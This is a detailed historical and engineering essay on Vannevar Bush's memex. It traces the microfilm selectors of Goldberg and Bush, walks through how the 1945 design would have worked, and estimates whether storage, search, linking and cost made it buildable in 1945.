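# Vannevar Bush's memex: how it was to work and whether it could have been built

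## The problem and the microfilm machines of the 1930s

The memex is an imaginary machine that the American engineer Vannevar Bush (1890–1974) described in *As We May Think* (1945), an essay for *The Atlantic Monthly*. It was to be a desk that stored one person's books, records and letters on microfilm, showed any page on a screen, and let the owner join pages into lasting trails. Nobody built one. Most later writers have approached it through hypertext, the linked text of the World Wide Web. Buckland (1992), in *Emanuel Goldberg, Electronic Document Retrieval, And Vannevar Bush's Memex*, objected that this approach leaves out the information machines of the 1930s. Bush took much of the memex's machinery from those machines.

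Bush spent the 1920s and 1930s at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he built analogue computers, machines that represent quantities as physical motion. The best known, the differential analyzer of 1930, solved differential equations with small wheels riding on turning discs. The farther a wheel sat from the centre of its disc, the faster it turned, and its accumulated rotation gave the area under a curve. *The Technical Evolution of Vannevar Bush's Memex* (Barnet, 2008) traces the memex to both the analyzer and his microfilm devices, in which Bush combined existing parts into machines that would take over some routine mental work. In 1939 he became president of the Carnegie Institution in Washington. During the Second World War he directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which coordinated some six thousand American scientists. The National Academy of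 Sciences (2024) calls it the greatest research programme in history.

### The unusable record

Bush complained that scientific publication had outrun anyone's ability to find and use what was in print, though he did not think that scientists published too much. Specialists had no time to take in the conclusions of thousands of other workers, and they still searched for the item they needed by methods that dated, he wrote, from "the days of square-rigged ships". His one historical case was Gregor Mendel, whose laws of heredity went unused for a generation because his paper never reached the few people who could have understood and extended it. Bush was sure that the same thing was happening all around him. He gave no figures for this, and lost discoveries are hard to count, so his claim rests mostly on the Mendel story.

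Bush blamed indexing as well as volume. He complained that a filing system puts an item in one place, under a letter or a number, so the searcher has to work down to it from class to subclass, then start again from the top for the next item. Barnet points out that his passage on this is the only block of text that appears word for word in the 1939, 1945 and 1967 versions of the essay. Buckland thinks Bush misunderstood indexing, since a classification brings related works together and cross-references lead from one heading to another. That objection seems right for a good library catalogue, but it is weaker for material that nobody has catalogued that way, such as one person's notes and letters.

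Bush was hopeful because the parts for a complicated document-handling machine were finally cheap and reliable enough. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had invented a calculating machine two centuries earlier, and Charles Babbage had tried to build a much larger one in the nineteenth century. Bush thought neither came into use because complicated parts cost too much to make and maintain. By 1945, a radio tube that would once have taken a master craftsman months to make cost thirty cents, and telephone exchanges ran reliably on hundreds of thousands of electrical contacts.

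### How a photoelectric selector finds a page

Microfilm is film that carries greatly reduced photographs of pages, which a reader enlarges by projection. The idea of copying documents this way goes back at least to 1853. In the 1920s banks began photographing cancelled cheques before returning them to customers, because this saved space and cut fraud. Bush reported that film could reduce a page's height and width by a factor of 20 and still give a fully clear image, which fits 400 pages in the area of one. Scholars had large hopes for microfilm, and the ideas of a library on film and a desk for reading it predate Bush. The novelist H. G. Wells wrote in 1938 of a "planetary memory" on film for all mankind, and Georges Sebille had already developed a reading station meant to hold 300,000 pages on twelve wide rolls.

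Records were hard to find on microfilm because a long spool held thousands of them in the order they had been photographed. Offices already sorted data with punched cards, on which a pattern of holes stands for a name or a number, and they could keep one card for each filmed document. But card readers handled only about 150 cards a minute, and the right card gave only the document's location on the film, so someone still had to find the frame. Several inventors saw that they could put the same kind of code on the film itself, as holes or dots. They could read the dots with a photocell, a device that produces a current when light falls on it. Talking films already used photocells to read the sound track beside the pictures.

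The result was the photoelectric selector. *Zeiss Ikon's "Statistical Machine"* (Buckland, 1995) explains the version that Emanuel Goldberg built in Dresden. When a clerk films a document, he also gives it a code for whatever people may later search by, such as an account number, a sales area or the amount of a cheque. The camera records this code as a pattern of opaque dots beside or beneath the page image. To search, the operator makes an opaque card with a few small holes in the pattern of the wanted code and places it between a lamp and the film. A photocell sits on the far side of the film. As the film runs past, some light gets past the dots of almost every frame, and the photocell produces a small current. When a frame's dots block every beam, the current drops and a circuit signals a match. A second set of lenses then projects the page for viewing or copying.

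Bush's machine, the Rapid Selector, which his team at MIT built from 1938 to 1940, worked the other way round. Its codes were clear spots on the film, and a match let light through in every position the search card prescribed and in no other. A single photocell cannot detect where light is coming from, so Bush needed one for each possible position.

Suppose, in an invented code with eight positions, that the wanted pattern is 2, 5 and 7. In Goldberg's machine, a frame with dots at 2 and 5 still lets the beam at 7 through, and the current continues. Only a frame that covers all three holes stops the current, so a single photocell can make the comparison. In Bush's machine, the electronics have to confirm that cells 2, 5 and 7 are lit at the same instant and that the other five are dark. Buckland judges this a much more difficult task and a less elegant design, and later builders of selectors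 followed Goldberg's approach. In Goldberg's machine, however, dots outside the beams don't affect the photocell, so a frame marked at 2, 3, 5 and 7 would also pass as a match, and whoever designs the codes has to allow for that.

Bush's team did better at copying. When the machine found a match, a lamp flashed for about a millionth of a second, and another camera photographed the page while the film kept moving. According to Kahn's *Microfilm Rapid Selector*, the searcher ended up with a new roll of film that held only the selected pages.

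### Goldberg, Otlet and Schürmeyer

Goldberg (1881–1970) was a Moscow-born chemist who became the first managing director of the camera firm Zeiss Ikon. In the mid-1920s he developed a microfilm that could hold the text of fifty Bibles on one square inch. He had designed his selector by May 1927, and two prototypes existed by 1931. That August he demonstrated the machine in a small technical session at the International Congress of Photography in Dresden, but his own popular lecture on talking films overshadowed the session. In October, a London audience gave the machine long applause.

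Very little came of Goldberg's selector. He had patented it as a "statistical machine", and a British journal translated his paper under the title "Method of Photographic Registration", so neither the patent nor the paper appeared to be about finding documents. In 1933 Nazis kidnapped Goldberg, who was of Jewish origin, and he left Germany, reaching Palestine in 1937. Zeiss Ikon never turned the selector into a product. Air raids later destroyed the working models, according to Veaner (2007), in *Book Reviews*.

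Other Europeans were thinking about what such machines might do for readers. Paul Otlet, a Belgian bibliographer, imagined in his *Traité de documentation* (1934) that people at home would read library books by television, opened to pages they had requested in advance. He also outlined a group of connected machines, "a veritable mechanical and collective brain", that would turn speech into text, give each piece of information its own identity and its links to the rest, file everything by classification code, retrieve it automatically and pass it to another machine for adding notes. For searching, Otlet discussed only punched-card equipment. Walter Schürmeyer, a librarian in Frankfurt, told a congress in Copenhagen in 1935 that he expected a machine that would use a photocell to find every film with a given code, copy it and put it back in sequence, so that a complete bibliography could be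 compiled without human labour. Like Otlet, he thought television might one day leave library reading rooms empty.

Buckland ranks both men ahead of Bush in their ideas about retrieval technology. That is fair for reading at a distance, since the memex was a private store inside a desk. The ranking is harder to apply to organising the material, because Otlet's machines would have arranged everything by classification code, the kind of order Bush wanted to get away from.

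### What Bush knew of Goldberg's work

Bush published almost nothing about where his selector came from. In 1992 Buckland gave three reasons to think that Bush did not know the details of Goldberg's machine when he built his own. Russell Coile, a research assistant on the MIT project, recalled no mention of Goldberg. Ralph Shaw, the librarian who tested a post-war successor to the Rapid Selector, told Goldberg in 1949 that he had been unaware of Goldberg's work. And Bush's team matched codes with a bank of photocells, whereas Goldberg's machine used only one. The third reason is the most persuasive, because engineers who had seen one photocell do the job would hardly have chosen to build a bank of them. Shaw's ignorance proves little, because he joined the work years later and could only know what Bush's circle had passed on.

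Bush could still have heard of Goldberg's machine from people around him. Two scientists from Eastman Kodak, which helped pay for Bush's selector, had attended the Dresden congress and were friends of Goldberg. IBM had licensed Goldberg's American patent. Watson Davis, an American promoter of microfilm who also spoke at Copenhagen in 1935, knew Bush, Goldberg, Otlet and Schürmeyer personally. Bush sat on a committee for which V. D. Tate wrote a 1937 report describing a similar device by the inventor Merle Gould, though not Goldberg's. Buckland guessed that Bush had picked up the general idea somewhere and worked out the details himself.

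Buckland returned to the question in a 2006 biography of Goldberg, and its readers disagree about the answer. Bawden (2010), in *Bush, Goldberg, Memex and the revision of history*, says the book shows that Bush and his colleagues certainly knew of the machine, even if they had some excuse for missing it at first. His example is the credit Shaw gave Goldberg in a 1949 article, but this isn't evidence of what they knew in the 1930s, because Goldberg himself had told Shaw about the patent by then. Bernstein (2006), in *Emanuel Goldberg*, is more careful. He writes that documents that reached Bush in 1938 referred to Goldberg's papers, but that Bush may not have read them, or may not have recognised what they were about.

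These accounts fit together if they concern different years. Buckland reported in 1995 that when Bush tried to patent his selector, the examiner cited the Zeiss Ikon machine as prior art. The website History of Information adds that this similarity prevented Bush from getting the patent. After that, Bush almost certainly knew of Goldberg. He could have known of him in 1938, when his team was starting on the design, but the design they chose suggests that he did not.

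### From the 1933 essay to July 1945

Bush later recalled that he had started on the memex in the early 1930s, but there is little documentation from those years. In 1933 he published "The Inscrutable 'Thirties'", an essay that touched on the promise of microfilm. Barnet and Tofts, in *Too Dimensional*, count it as the first version of the memex essay. Barnet's 2008 article dates the first version to 1939, which is probably safer because the first extensive description of the machine is from that year.

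In 1937 Bush described something like the memex in a letter to Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, which had paid for one of his analyzers. He was already working with photocells and film on a machine for the US Navy, meant to count matching letters in coded messages, and in the same year he drew up his proposal for a library microfilm selector. Buckland supposes that the selector prototype prompted the memex essay, but the letter suggests that Bush had a personal machine in mind before his team began the prototype in 1938.

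*Fortune* very probably never printed "Mechanization and the Record", the draft with the full description. Monoskop's *Vannevar Bush* lists it as a 1939 *Fortune* article, and Barnet also speaks of it as being "in print". But Barnet's bibliography gives only a box number among Bush's papers in the Library of Congress, and Monoskop's entry has no month, volume or page, although its entries for the 1945 magazine articles have all three. Kahn, who studied the archives with James Nyce, describes the text as a manuscript they found at MIT and dates it to around 1938, before Bush left for Washington. In *Innovation, pragmaticism, and technological continuity*, Buckland cites Nyce and Kahn (1989) and writes that Bush wrote the essay in 1939 and published it in 1945.

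The text stayed unpublished for most of the war. In November 1944 Bush was writing to Edward Weeks, editor of *The Atlantic Monthly*, about how closely brain cells resemble relay circuits, the electrical switches of a telephone exchange. The essay came out the following July, and Bush now opened it by asking what physicists should do once they no longer had weapons to make. Further on, he kept some older material. He mentions "a recent World Fair" where visitors could hear the Voder, a keyboard machine that produced speech, but that fair had opened in New York in 1939.

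## The 1945 design, operation by operation

### Indexes and association

Bush designed the memex because he was dissatisfied with filing systems. After finding one item, he wrote, the searcher has to "emerge from the system and re-enter on a new path". For example, a reader whose page on archery makes him wonder how wood bends must go back to the top of the catalogue and work down again through physics.

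Bush wrote that the mind works by association. It holds one item and jumps at once to another that the first suggests, along a web of trails in the cells of the brain. He thought a machine might select items in the same way, though he did not expect it to match the mind's speed or flexibility. But people forget items, especially those on trails they seldom follow, and he thought a machine could do decisively better at preserving items permanently and clearly.

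Barnet points out that this picture of the mind was itself technological, since Bush imagined recall as a kind of mechanical switching. If so, the analogy is weak evidence for the design, because Bush had already described the mind in terms of a machine. But the design doesn't really need the analogy, because a link from one page to another saves a trip to the catalogue however the brain stores memories.

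The memex also keeps an index. The owner calls up a book through what Bush called "the usual scheme of indexing", then follows links from the first page he reaches. An item needs an index number before any other item can point to it. Nelson (1972), who had coined the word "hypertext", was right about where Bush's interest lay but went too far in writing that Bush rejected indexing. He found it strange that specialists in information retrieval, who mostly indexed documents by content, had taken the essay so much to heart.

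### The desk and its controls

The memex, a name Bush said he had coined at random, looks like an ordinary desk apart from the equipment on top. Slanting translucent screens show enlarged pages from the film inside. The desk has several viewing positions, so the owner can leave one page up while he looks for another. He controls it with a keyboard, sets of buttons and some levers, and he photographs papers by laying them on a transparent plate. The film sits in one end of the desk, and machinery takes up most of the rest. Bush said the owner could presumably also operate it from a distance, but he did not explain how.

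He also left out the number of screens and the position of the keyboard. When *Life* magazine reprinted a shortened version of Bush's essay in September 1945, its editors added drawings that filled in some of these details. In one, the operator has a page on the left-hand screen and writes notes about it on the right-hand one. The captions are inconsistent about how the machine files things: one describes the memex as filing material by association, "like the brain", while another describes film "filed by code numbers". The second is closer to the essay, in which the associations are marks that the owner adds to a numbered store.

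### Adding material and calling it up

Most of the memex's contents arrive on microfilm, including the owner's business letters and the books, pictures, newspapers and current periodicals he buys. He drops the film into place. To add anything else, such as a handwritten note or a photograph, he lays it on the copying plate and presses a lever. A camera then copies it onto the next blank space in a section of the film, using dry photography, which needs no chemical bath. Bush expected the film to have so much room that the owner could add material without being selective.

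To call up a book, the owner taps its code on the keyboard, and the title page appears on one of the screens. The codes he uses often are mnemonic, so he seldom has to look them up. When he does, a single key projects his code book. He turns pages with a lever. Pushing it a little to the right moves him through the book one page at a time, just slowly enough to recognise each. Pushing it further moves him 10 pages at a time, and further still, 100. Pushing it to the left does the same backwards. Getting from the title page to the 347th page after it would take 3 steps of 100, 4 of 10 and 7 of 1. A special button takes him to the first page of "the index", by which Bush probably meant the index of the book on the screen, though he could have meant an index of the whole library.

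The owner can also write in the margins. Bush suggested a stylus like the telautograph's, a device in railway waiting rooms that reproduced handwriting sent over a wire. The owner would write on the projected page as if it were paper, and some form of dry photography would record the marks. In the 1945 text the owner makes a link by tapping a key, though Barnet describes him using the stylus for this as well.

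### Joining two items

Bush considered everything up to this point conventional. The essential feature of the memex was what he called associative indexing, which let any item call up another directly. This required a way for the owner to tie two items together.

To build a trail, the owner names it, enters the name in his code book and taps it out on the keyboard. The two items he is joining appear side by side on the screens. At the foot of each are several blank code spaces, and a pointer marks one space on each item. When he taps a single key, the machine puts the trail's name in both marked spaces and adds to each, out of his view, a set of dots for a photocell to read. The dots on each item give the index number of the other.

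From then on, when either item is on a screen, the owner can bring up the other by tapping a button below the code space. After he has joined many items under one name, he can run through them in order, quickly or slowly, with a lever like the one that turns pages. Bush compared this to gathering pages from widely separated sources and binding them into a new book, except that an item can belong to many trails.

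The procedure in *Life* is slightly different. The operator writes a new note and puts code symbols at the bottom, and the machine photographs it, which ties the note to the earlier page. The caption describes no mark being made on the earlier page. Without one, the operator could go only from the note to the page.

Bush's trails are sequences, so the reader has no choices to make except where trails cross. Nelson thought this came from Bush's interest in microfilm, but film can't be the whole explanation. A page with six code spaces could lead to six different places, so the same mechanism would have supported a branching web. The sequence seems to come at least as much from the lever and from Bush's idea of a trail as a kind of book.

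### The Turkish bow

Bush's main example is a memex owner interested in the origin and properties of the bow and arrow. He wants to know why the short Turkish bow was apparently better than the English long bow in the skirmishes of the Crusades, and he has dozens of books and articles that might help. He looks through an encyclopedia, finds an interesting but sketchy article and leaves it on the screen. He then finds another useful item in a history and ties the two together. He continues in this way, building a trail of many items. Occasionally he adds a comment of his own, either linking it into the main trail or attaching it to a particular item by a side trail.

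When he realises that the bow depended a lot on the elasticity of the available materials, he starts a side trail through textbooks on elasticity and tables of physical constants. He adds a handwritten page of his own analysis.

Several years later, the memex's owner is talking with a friend about the odd ways in which people resist innovations, even ones of vital interest to them. He has a trail on one example, the Europeans' failure to adopt the Turkish bow even though they were outranged. He brings up the code book and taps a few keys, and the first item of the trail appears. He runs through the trail with the lever, stopping where something interests him and following side trails. Then he uses a reproducer to photograph the whole trail and gives the copy to his friend, who puts it into his own memex and links it into a more general trail there.

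The owner built this trail to answer a question about weapons and later used it in a conversation about resistance to change. He connected the two subjects himself, when he remembered that he had a trail on the bow. A catalogue entry under archery would probably not have led him to that connection, and neither did the memex. The memex gave him back the pages, which he could hardly have remembered in such detail.

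### The trail with numbers

Bush gave no item numbers, but some gaps in his description become visible only when the items are numbered. Suppose the encyclopedia article is item 210, the history page is item 845, and the owner's handwritten comment is item 1502. The owner joins them in that order on a trail called BOW. From the history page he also starts a side trail, called ELASTIC, to a textbook page numbered 633. He makes three joins: 210 with 845, 845 with 1502, and 845 with 633. Each entry in the table gives the word he can read in a code space, followed by the number that the hidden dots stand for.

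| Item | First code space | Second code space | Third code space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210, encyclopedia article | BOW, 845 | blank | blank |
| 845, page of the history | BOW, 210 | BOW, 1502 | ELASTIC, 633 |
| 1502, owner's comment | BOW, 845 | blank | blank |
| 633, textbook page | ELASTIC, 845 | blank | blank |

The history page is in the middle of the trail, so it needs two spaces, one linking back to the encyclopedia and one linking on to the owner's comment. Both spaces carry the word BOW, with a button below each. The owner can't see the dots, so he can't tell which button leads where. Similarly, the lever is supposed to run forwards and backwards along the trail, but nothing Bush puts on item 845 marks one direction as forward.

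Bush did not discuss this, but an engineer could have worked around it. The machine might record the item it has just left and always choose the BOW space that does not lead back there. If it arrives at 845 from 210, it goes on to 1502. This rule fails when the owner comes across page 845 while reading the history itself, because then the machine has not arrived from anywhere on the trail. It also fails if the side trail is called BOW too, since the page would then have three spaces with that name. Bush had the owner name a trail but did not say whether a side trail gets its own name. A fixed order would be more reliable, with the left-hand space of each pair always leading back and the right-hand one always leading on. This would require the machine to control the pointer that picks the space, and Bush did not say whether the machine or the owner sets that pointer.

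The code book entry for BOW must include the number of the trail's first item, 210, as well as the trail's name. In Bush's account the owner enters only the name, yet can later bring up the first item with a few keystrokes. The marks on the pages can't identify that item, because items 210 and 1502, the two ends of the trail, each have a single BOW space.

A trail would also be hard to correct. If the owner later found an article, item 977, that belonged between the encyclopedia (item 210) and the history (item 845), he could join 210 to 977 and 977 to 845. But Bush describes joined items as "permanently joined", so the old link from 210 to 845 would stay, and there would be two ways forward from 210. To get a single sequence, he would have to build the trail again under a new name, which would use more code spaces on every page in it.

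Nelson thought Bush's description raised a more general form of the problem without solving it. If an item can belong to many trails, the reader needs some way to see where he can go from it and what each choice means. The visible names solve part of this, since anyone at the history page can see that ELASTIC and BOW lead to different places. But a short code word reveals little more, and it would be least helpful to a reader who had not made the trail.

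### The copy in the friend's memex

The friend is such a reader, and he has a worse problem than unfamiliar names, because the copied codes can point to the wrong items in his memex. Suppose the reproducer copies the four pages with everything in their code spaces, and the friend's memex stores them as items 3001 to 3004. The copy of the encyclopedia article still has dots for 845. Item 845 in his memex might be a page about roses, and tapping the button under BOW would then bring up that page.

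Whether this happens depends on what an index number is, which Bush did not define. If publishers printed a number on every page of film, and each page had the same number in every memex, the dots on published pages would work anywhere. Two details in the essay suggest that at least some numbers are specific to one memex. Frequently used codes are mnemonic, which suggests that the owner chose them. The camera also puts each new note in the next blank space on the film, so two owners could easily give different notes the same number.

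The friend's memex could renumber the pages as they came in. It would need a list showing that 210 had become 3001, 845 had become 3002 and so on, and it would have to write new dots throughout. Because the old dots are permanent, the reproducer would have to leave them off the copy and send the list of links separately. Alternatively, every owner could have his own number, placed before the numbers of his notes like an area code before a local telephone number. The machine would then have to find an item by its full number wherever it was on the film.

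Even without any of this, the friend would get something useful. If the reproducer photographed the main trail in order, the friend could page through the copy like a short book. He could also join its first page to a trail of his own, which may be all Bush meant by linking it into "the more general trail". He would lose the side trails unless someone told him where they branched off. If he already owned the same encyclopedia, he would have two copies of the article, with his own links on one and his friend's on the other.

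Bush seems not to have dealt with this later either. In "Memex II", a version he wrote in 1959, he proposed storing items in crystals. In the explanation Barnet quotes, the first part of an item's code picks out a crystal, the next part a level inside it, and the rest the individual item. Such a code is an address inside one particular machine, so it would mean something else in a friend's.

### Professions, encyclopedias and trail blazers

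Bush expected professionals to use trails in their daily work. A lawyer would have the opinions and decisions of his whole career linked together, along with those of friends and authorities. A physician puzzled by a patient's reactions would find the trail he had made while studying an earlier case and run quickly through similar case histories, with side references to the classic works on anatomy and tissue structure. A chemist trying to synthesise a compound would have the chemical literature in his laboratory, with trails from each compound to others like it and side trails to their physical and chemical behaviour.

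The historian uses another kind of trail, a skip trail, which runs beside a long chronological account of a people and stops only at the most important items. At any point he can switch to trails about the same period elsewhere and follow them across the whole of civilisation. Nelson describes the skip trail as a selection of highlights from a main trail. The memex would record it in the code spaces as a separate trail with its own name, so an important page in the middle of both trails would need four spaces.

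The physician can rely on a trail he made himself, but the patent attorney in Bush's list has millions of issued patents on call, with trails to every point that interests his client. No one person could have read that many patents, let alone linked them, so Bush expected people to buy or inherit trails as well as make them. He predicted "wholly new forms of encyclopedias" with a mesh of trails already running through them. The owner would drop them into his memex and add his own links. Numbering is easier here than in the friend's case, because a publisher can number and link the pages before selling the film. The encyclopedia would only need a block of numbers that the owner was not already using.

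Bush also foresaw a new profession of trail blazers, who would enjoy finding useful routes through the enormous mass of published work. Their trails would run through books from many publishers, so each trail would need either numbers that meant the same thing in every memex or a copy of every page along it. He thought the effect on teaching would be large. A scholar's students would inherit both his published results and the trails he had followed to reach them, which Bush called "the entire scaffolding".

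## Could it have been built in 1945?

### Fitting the library into the desk

Bush gave enough figures in 1945 to estimate how many pages a memex's film would hold. He wrote that an owner who added 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill it. Over 200 years, that is 5,000 × 365 × 200, or 365 million pages. He also wrote that a library of a million volumes would fit into one end of a desk. At 365 pages a volume, that is also 365 million pages.

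The volume depends on the reduction ratio, which is how many times smaller each side of a page is on film. Bush said that 20 to 1 was already practical and assumed 100 to 1 for the future. A letter-size page measures 216 by 279 millimetres, so at 100 to 1 its image covers about 6 square millimetres. On film 0.1 millimetres thick, each page takes up 0.6 cubic millimetres, and 365 million pages take up about 0.22 cubic metres. At 20 to 1, each side of the image is five times as long, so the library needs 25 times as much film.

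| | At 100 to 1 | At 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a page on film | 2.2 × 2.8 mm | 10.8 × 14.0 mm |
| Film per page | 0.6 mm³ | 15 mm³ |
| Film for 365 million pages | 0.22 m³ | 5.5 m³ |
| Length, if it filled 35 mm film from edge to edge | 63 km | 1,570 km |

A desk 1.5 metres wide, 75 centimetres deep and 75 centimetres high encloses 0.84 cubic metres. The film would fill about a quarter of that space at a reduction of 100 to 1, but more than six such desks at 20 to 1.

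These figures leave out spools, codes and the gaps between pages, which took up a lot of room in practice. *Information Selection Systems Retrieving Replica Copies*, a 1961 survey by Bagg and Stevens for the US National Bureau of Standards, describes reels that held 36,000 coded pages in 660 cubic inches, with each page reduced only 8-fold. On those reels, Bush's library would fill about 110 cubic metres, the volume of a large room, and a quarter of the desk would hold about 2,000 books.

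As early as 1839, John Benjamin Dancer of Manchester photographically reduced a twenty-inch document to an eighth of an inch, a ratio of 160 to 1, and its writing was legible under a microscope. But ordinary microfilm was too coarse for reductions of even 100 to 1. At that ratio, a small letter 1.5 millimetres high on paper becomes 0.015 millimetres high. The film in the Rapid Selector of 1961 could separate up to 120 lines in a millimetre, or fewer than two across the height of that letter. The film in FileSearch, a selector also of 1961, could separate 200 in a millimetre, or three across the letter. At 20 to 1, even the Rapid Selector's film would give nine. Goldberg's special film of the 1920s was fine enough for 100 to 1, but a speck of dust a fiftieth of a millimetre across would still have covered a whole letter. LaHood, in *Microfilm as Used in Reproduction and Transmission Systems*,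 doubted that extreme reductions would be practical except for copying from one film to another.

A reduction of 20 to 1, rather than 100 to 1, would have been enough for an owner with a smaller library. At that ratio, 0.22 cubic metres of tightly packed film holds 14.6 million pages, or 40,000 books. That is far more than most people own, so storage was probably the easiest part of the memex to build.

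### Finding one page

When the owner taps a book's code, its title page is supposed to appear promptly. The photoelectric selectors of the time could not have done this, because they searched sequentially, checking every item in turn. Bush expected selectors to survey a thousand items a second. At that speed, searching 365 million pages would take a little over four days. In 1958, Bagg and Greenwald reported a speed of 2,400 pages a minute in *The Rapid Selector Development Program at the National Bureau of Standards*. At that speed, the search would take about 106 days.

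On average the page would turn up halfway through, but two days is still far too long for someone following a thought. Smaller images would help, since each foot of film would hold more of them, but at the 1958 machine's five feet a second, the 63 kilometres of film would still take more than eleven hours to run. A memex with only 2,000 books would take about five hours to search at 2,400 pages a minute.

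The memex therefore needed direct selection, which means going straight to an item by its number. Bush described in his essay how a telephone exchange does this. Each digit the caller dials cuts the possible lines to a tenth, so nine digits are enough to pick out one item in 365 million. He thought electronic switches could complete the selection in a hundredth of a second. But an exchange connects fixed wires, while the memex would have to bring a piece of film in front of a lens, and Bush did not say how it would do that.

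One possibility was to cut the film into short rolls. At a reduction of 100 to 1, the library would fill about 2,060 rolls, each 100 feet long. A machine that the film company Recordak was developing in 1961 ran film at ten feet a second and took up to two seconds to stop and back up to the right frame, so it could reach any page on a roll within about twelve seconds. But its operator loaded each roll by hand, and the memex would have had to fetch the right roll automatically, as a jukebox fetches a record.

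Flat sheets might have worked better. According to a note that Bagg and Stevens cite, Bush told Watson Davis in November 1932 that he favoured large sheets of film, perhaps 20 by 12 inches, with "a coordinate method of indexing". Bagg and Stevens thought he might have meant indexing in the engineer's sense of moving a part to a set position. If so, he was already thinking about direct selection. At a reduction of 100 to 1, one such sheet would hold about 25,000 pages, and the whole library would make a stack of 14,000 sheets, 1.4 metres high. The machine would pull out one sheet and slide it to the right row and column, so no page would travel more than about half a metre.

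Both arrangements make it hard to join pages, because the owner has to see the two items side by side. If the two items were on the same roll or sheet, as two pages of one book usually would be, the machine could not bring them to two lenses at once. It would need a second copy of the film, or some way to hold the first image on its screen after the film had moved on.

### Adding links and notes

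To make a link, the machine has to add dots to film that is already developed. An index number for 365 million items needs 29 dot positions, each either dark or clear, because 28 positions give only about 268 million combinations. On the Bureau of Standards' film of 1958, each dot was about half a millimetre across. Twenty-nine dots of that size cover 8 square millimetres, which is more than a whole page reduced 100 to 1. A page reduced 20 to 1 would have had room for several links with dots of that size. The memex could also have used smaller dots, since it would read them from a page that was standing still and enlarged.

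A harder problem is that developed and fixed film no longer reacts to light, so new codes can't be exposed onto it. In 1954 a committee that Bush headed reviewed machines that might search patents for the US Patent Office. Bagg and Stevens quote its finding that codes on microfilm "cannot be changed or added to" without recopying or splicing the entire roll. So nine years after the essay, Bush's own committee knew of no practical way to join two items as he had described.

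An engineer might have avoided the problem by punching small holes in the film or putting a magnetic strip beside each page. In 1958, Bagg and Greenwald were considering magnetic material for indexing information that needed regular updating. The links could also have gone on punched cards, filed by item number, so the film would never have needed new marks. When the owner pressed a button, the machine would have looked up a card and read the next item's number from it. Bush disliked this kind of index lookup, but the machine would have done it for the owner.

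Adding new pages and handwritten notes to the memex depended on dry photography. In 1945 Bush pointed to films containing diazo dyes, which need only ammonia gas to make the picture permanent. He admitted that the process was slow and hoped someone would speed it up. Thirteen years later, Bagg and Greenwald still found that only conventional silver film was fast enough to photograph documents. They used Kalfax, a dry film developed by heat, only to copy film they had already made.

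The memex could have added new pages without dry photography. LaHood describes Ultrafax, an experimental system from the Radio Corporation of America that sent pages by radio and whose film processor delivered a finished frame in 45 seconds. An owner might have accepted that wait for a new letter or photograph. But such a processor would not have helped him write in the margin of an existing page, because he would have had to photograph the page again with his note on it and redirect every link to the new copy.

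Film would have been a small part of the cost. In 1961 a hundred feet of it cost $6.50 including processing, so 63 kilometres would have cost about $13,400, if ordinary film could have held such small pages. The machinery was much more expensive. Bagg and Stevens priced one Rapid Selector system at about $85,000, of which $45,000 was for preparing the film and $40,000 for searching it. The system could not make links. Filing a page cost another five cents, so an owner who filed 5,000 pages a day would have spent $250 a day. Bush avoided most of that expense by assuming publishers would sell books already on film.

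### The Comparator

Bush had already tried to build two machines that combined film, photocells and electronics. One was the Comparator, which he designed for the US Navy's codebreakers in 1937. It was to run two coded messages past each other and count the places where both had the same letter. Messages enciphered with the same machine settings have more of these matches than chance would produce. According to Burke's *It Wasn't All Magic* (2002), a history published by the National Security Agency, Bush wanted to put the messages on microfilm. This was too difficult to do by the mid-1938 deadline, so his students used wide paper tape, which ran at less than half the speed he needed.

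The Comparator reached Washington in June 1938 and would not start. Its punch and printer were missing because the project manager had left them in a safe-deposit box in Cambridge, Massachusetts, while he was on his honeymoon. He had the machine running by November, but it soon broke down. Only the electronic counters had proved reliable, and nobody could get the punch to make accurate tapes. In 1940 the head of the codebreaking section admitted that the machine had never worked. MIT rebuilt it, and in 1942 it helped to break a Japanese naval attaché cipher.

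Bush's team had expected the electronics to be the hardest part, but the mechanical parts gave them more trouble. The memex might well have had the same problem, because it would have had to move film to an exact position every time the owner tapped a key.

The Navy also ordered a second Comparator, this time on microfilm. In November 1941 John Howard, who was in charge of it, reported that the film was deforming in tests. Barnet tells a similar story about the Rapid Selector and says that no working machine was ready until the autumn of 1943. Burke's version is more convincing because he gives the date of Howard's letter and the contract it concerned. Bagg and Stevens also date the Rapid Selector to 1938–1940. Warping did affect selectors, though. Bagg and Greenwald found that one common type of film warped permanently if left in a hot projector, which usually put the codes out of line.

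### The Rapid Selector and its successors

The Rapid Selector was much closer to the memex, because it was meant to find documents. Eastman Kodak and the National Cash Register Company each gave $10,000 for it. In February 1938, Bush proposed to build an experimental machine, try it in a library, and then develop it for libraries generally. His team finished a machine, but Buckland writes that nobody used it operationally, except apparently for codebreaking.

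Little evidence of it survives. Kahn says there are no photographs or original drawings, only a schematic that Thomas Bagg put together later. Bagg's descriptions differ on the number of photocells. In 1958 he and Greenwald wrote that the machine had one, like Goldberg's, but in 1961 he and Stevens described a bank of them. The later description is more detailed, including a code of 12 fields with 27 positions each, and is probably more reliable.

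Speeds are hard to compare, because some sources count pages and others count codes.

| Machine | Speed per minute | What the figure counts | Planned or achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Rapid Selector, 1938–1940 | 60,000 | "items" | planned |
| Engineering Research Associates selector, 1949 | 70,000–120,000 | codes, up to six for each frame | planned |
| Bureau of Standards selector, 1958 | 2,400 | pages | achieved |
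| Bureau of Ships selector, 1961 | about 2,000 | pages | achieved |

The MIT figure can't refer to full pages. Barnet gives the planned film speed as six feet a second, which leaves only 0.07 inches of film for each item, while a page and its code took up an inch and a half on the 1958 machine. Kahn gives the speed as about 120 frames in two minutes, or one a second. He may have meant 120,000, or 1,000 a second, which would match the plan.

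After the war, three members of Bush's team built a new selector at Engineering Research Associates in Minnesota, with money from the US Department of Commerce. Physics Today's *Automatic Librarian* (1949) announced that it could scan more than 60,000 "subjects" a minute and hold almost 500,000 library cards on a reel. Bagg and Stevens give the design capacity as 72,000 frames with 432,000 codes. The figure of almost 500,000 probably came from counting each code as a card. At full speed, the machine would have checked 12,000 to 20,000 frames a minute.

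It could search for only one code in each run. Like the MIT machine, it copied frames with a flash lamp whose power supply needed time to recover, so it had to slow the film down when the next frame also matched. A reader who wanted ten pages in a row would have faced this delay on nearly every page. Engineers from the Bureau of Standards fixed most of the mechanical faults, but the machine was abandoned because of the copying delays.

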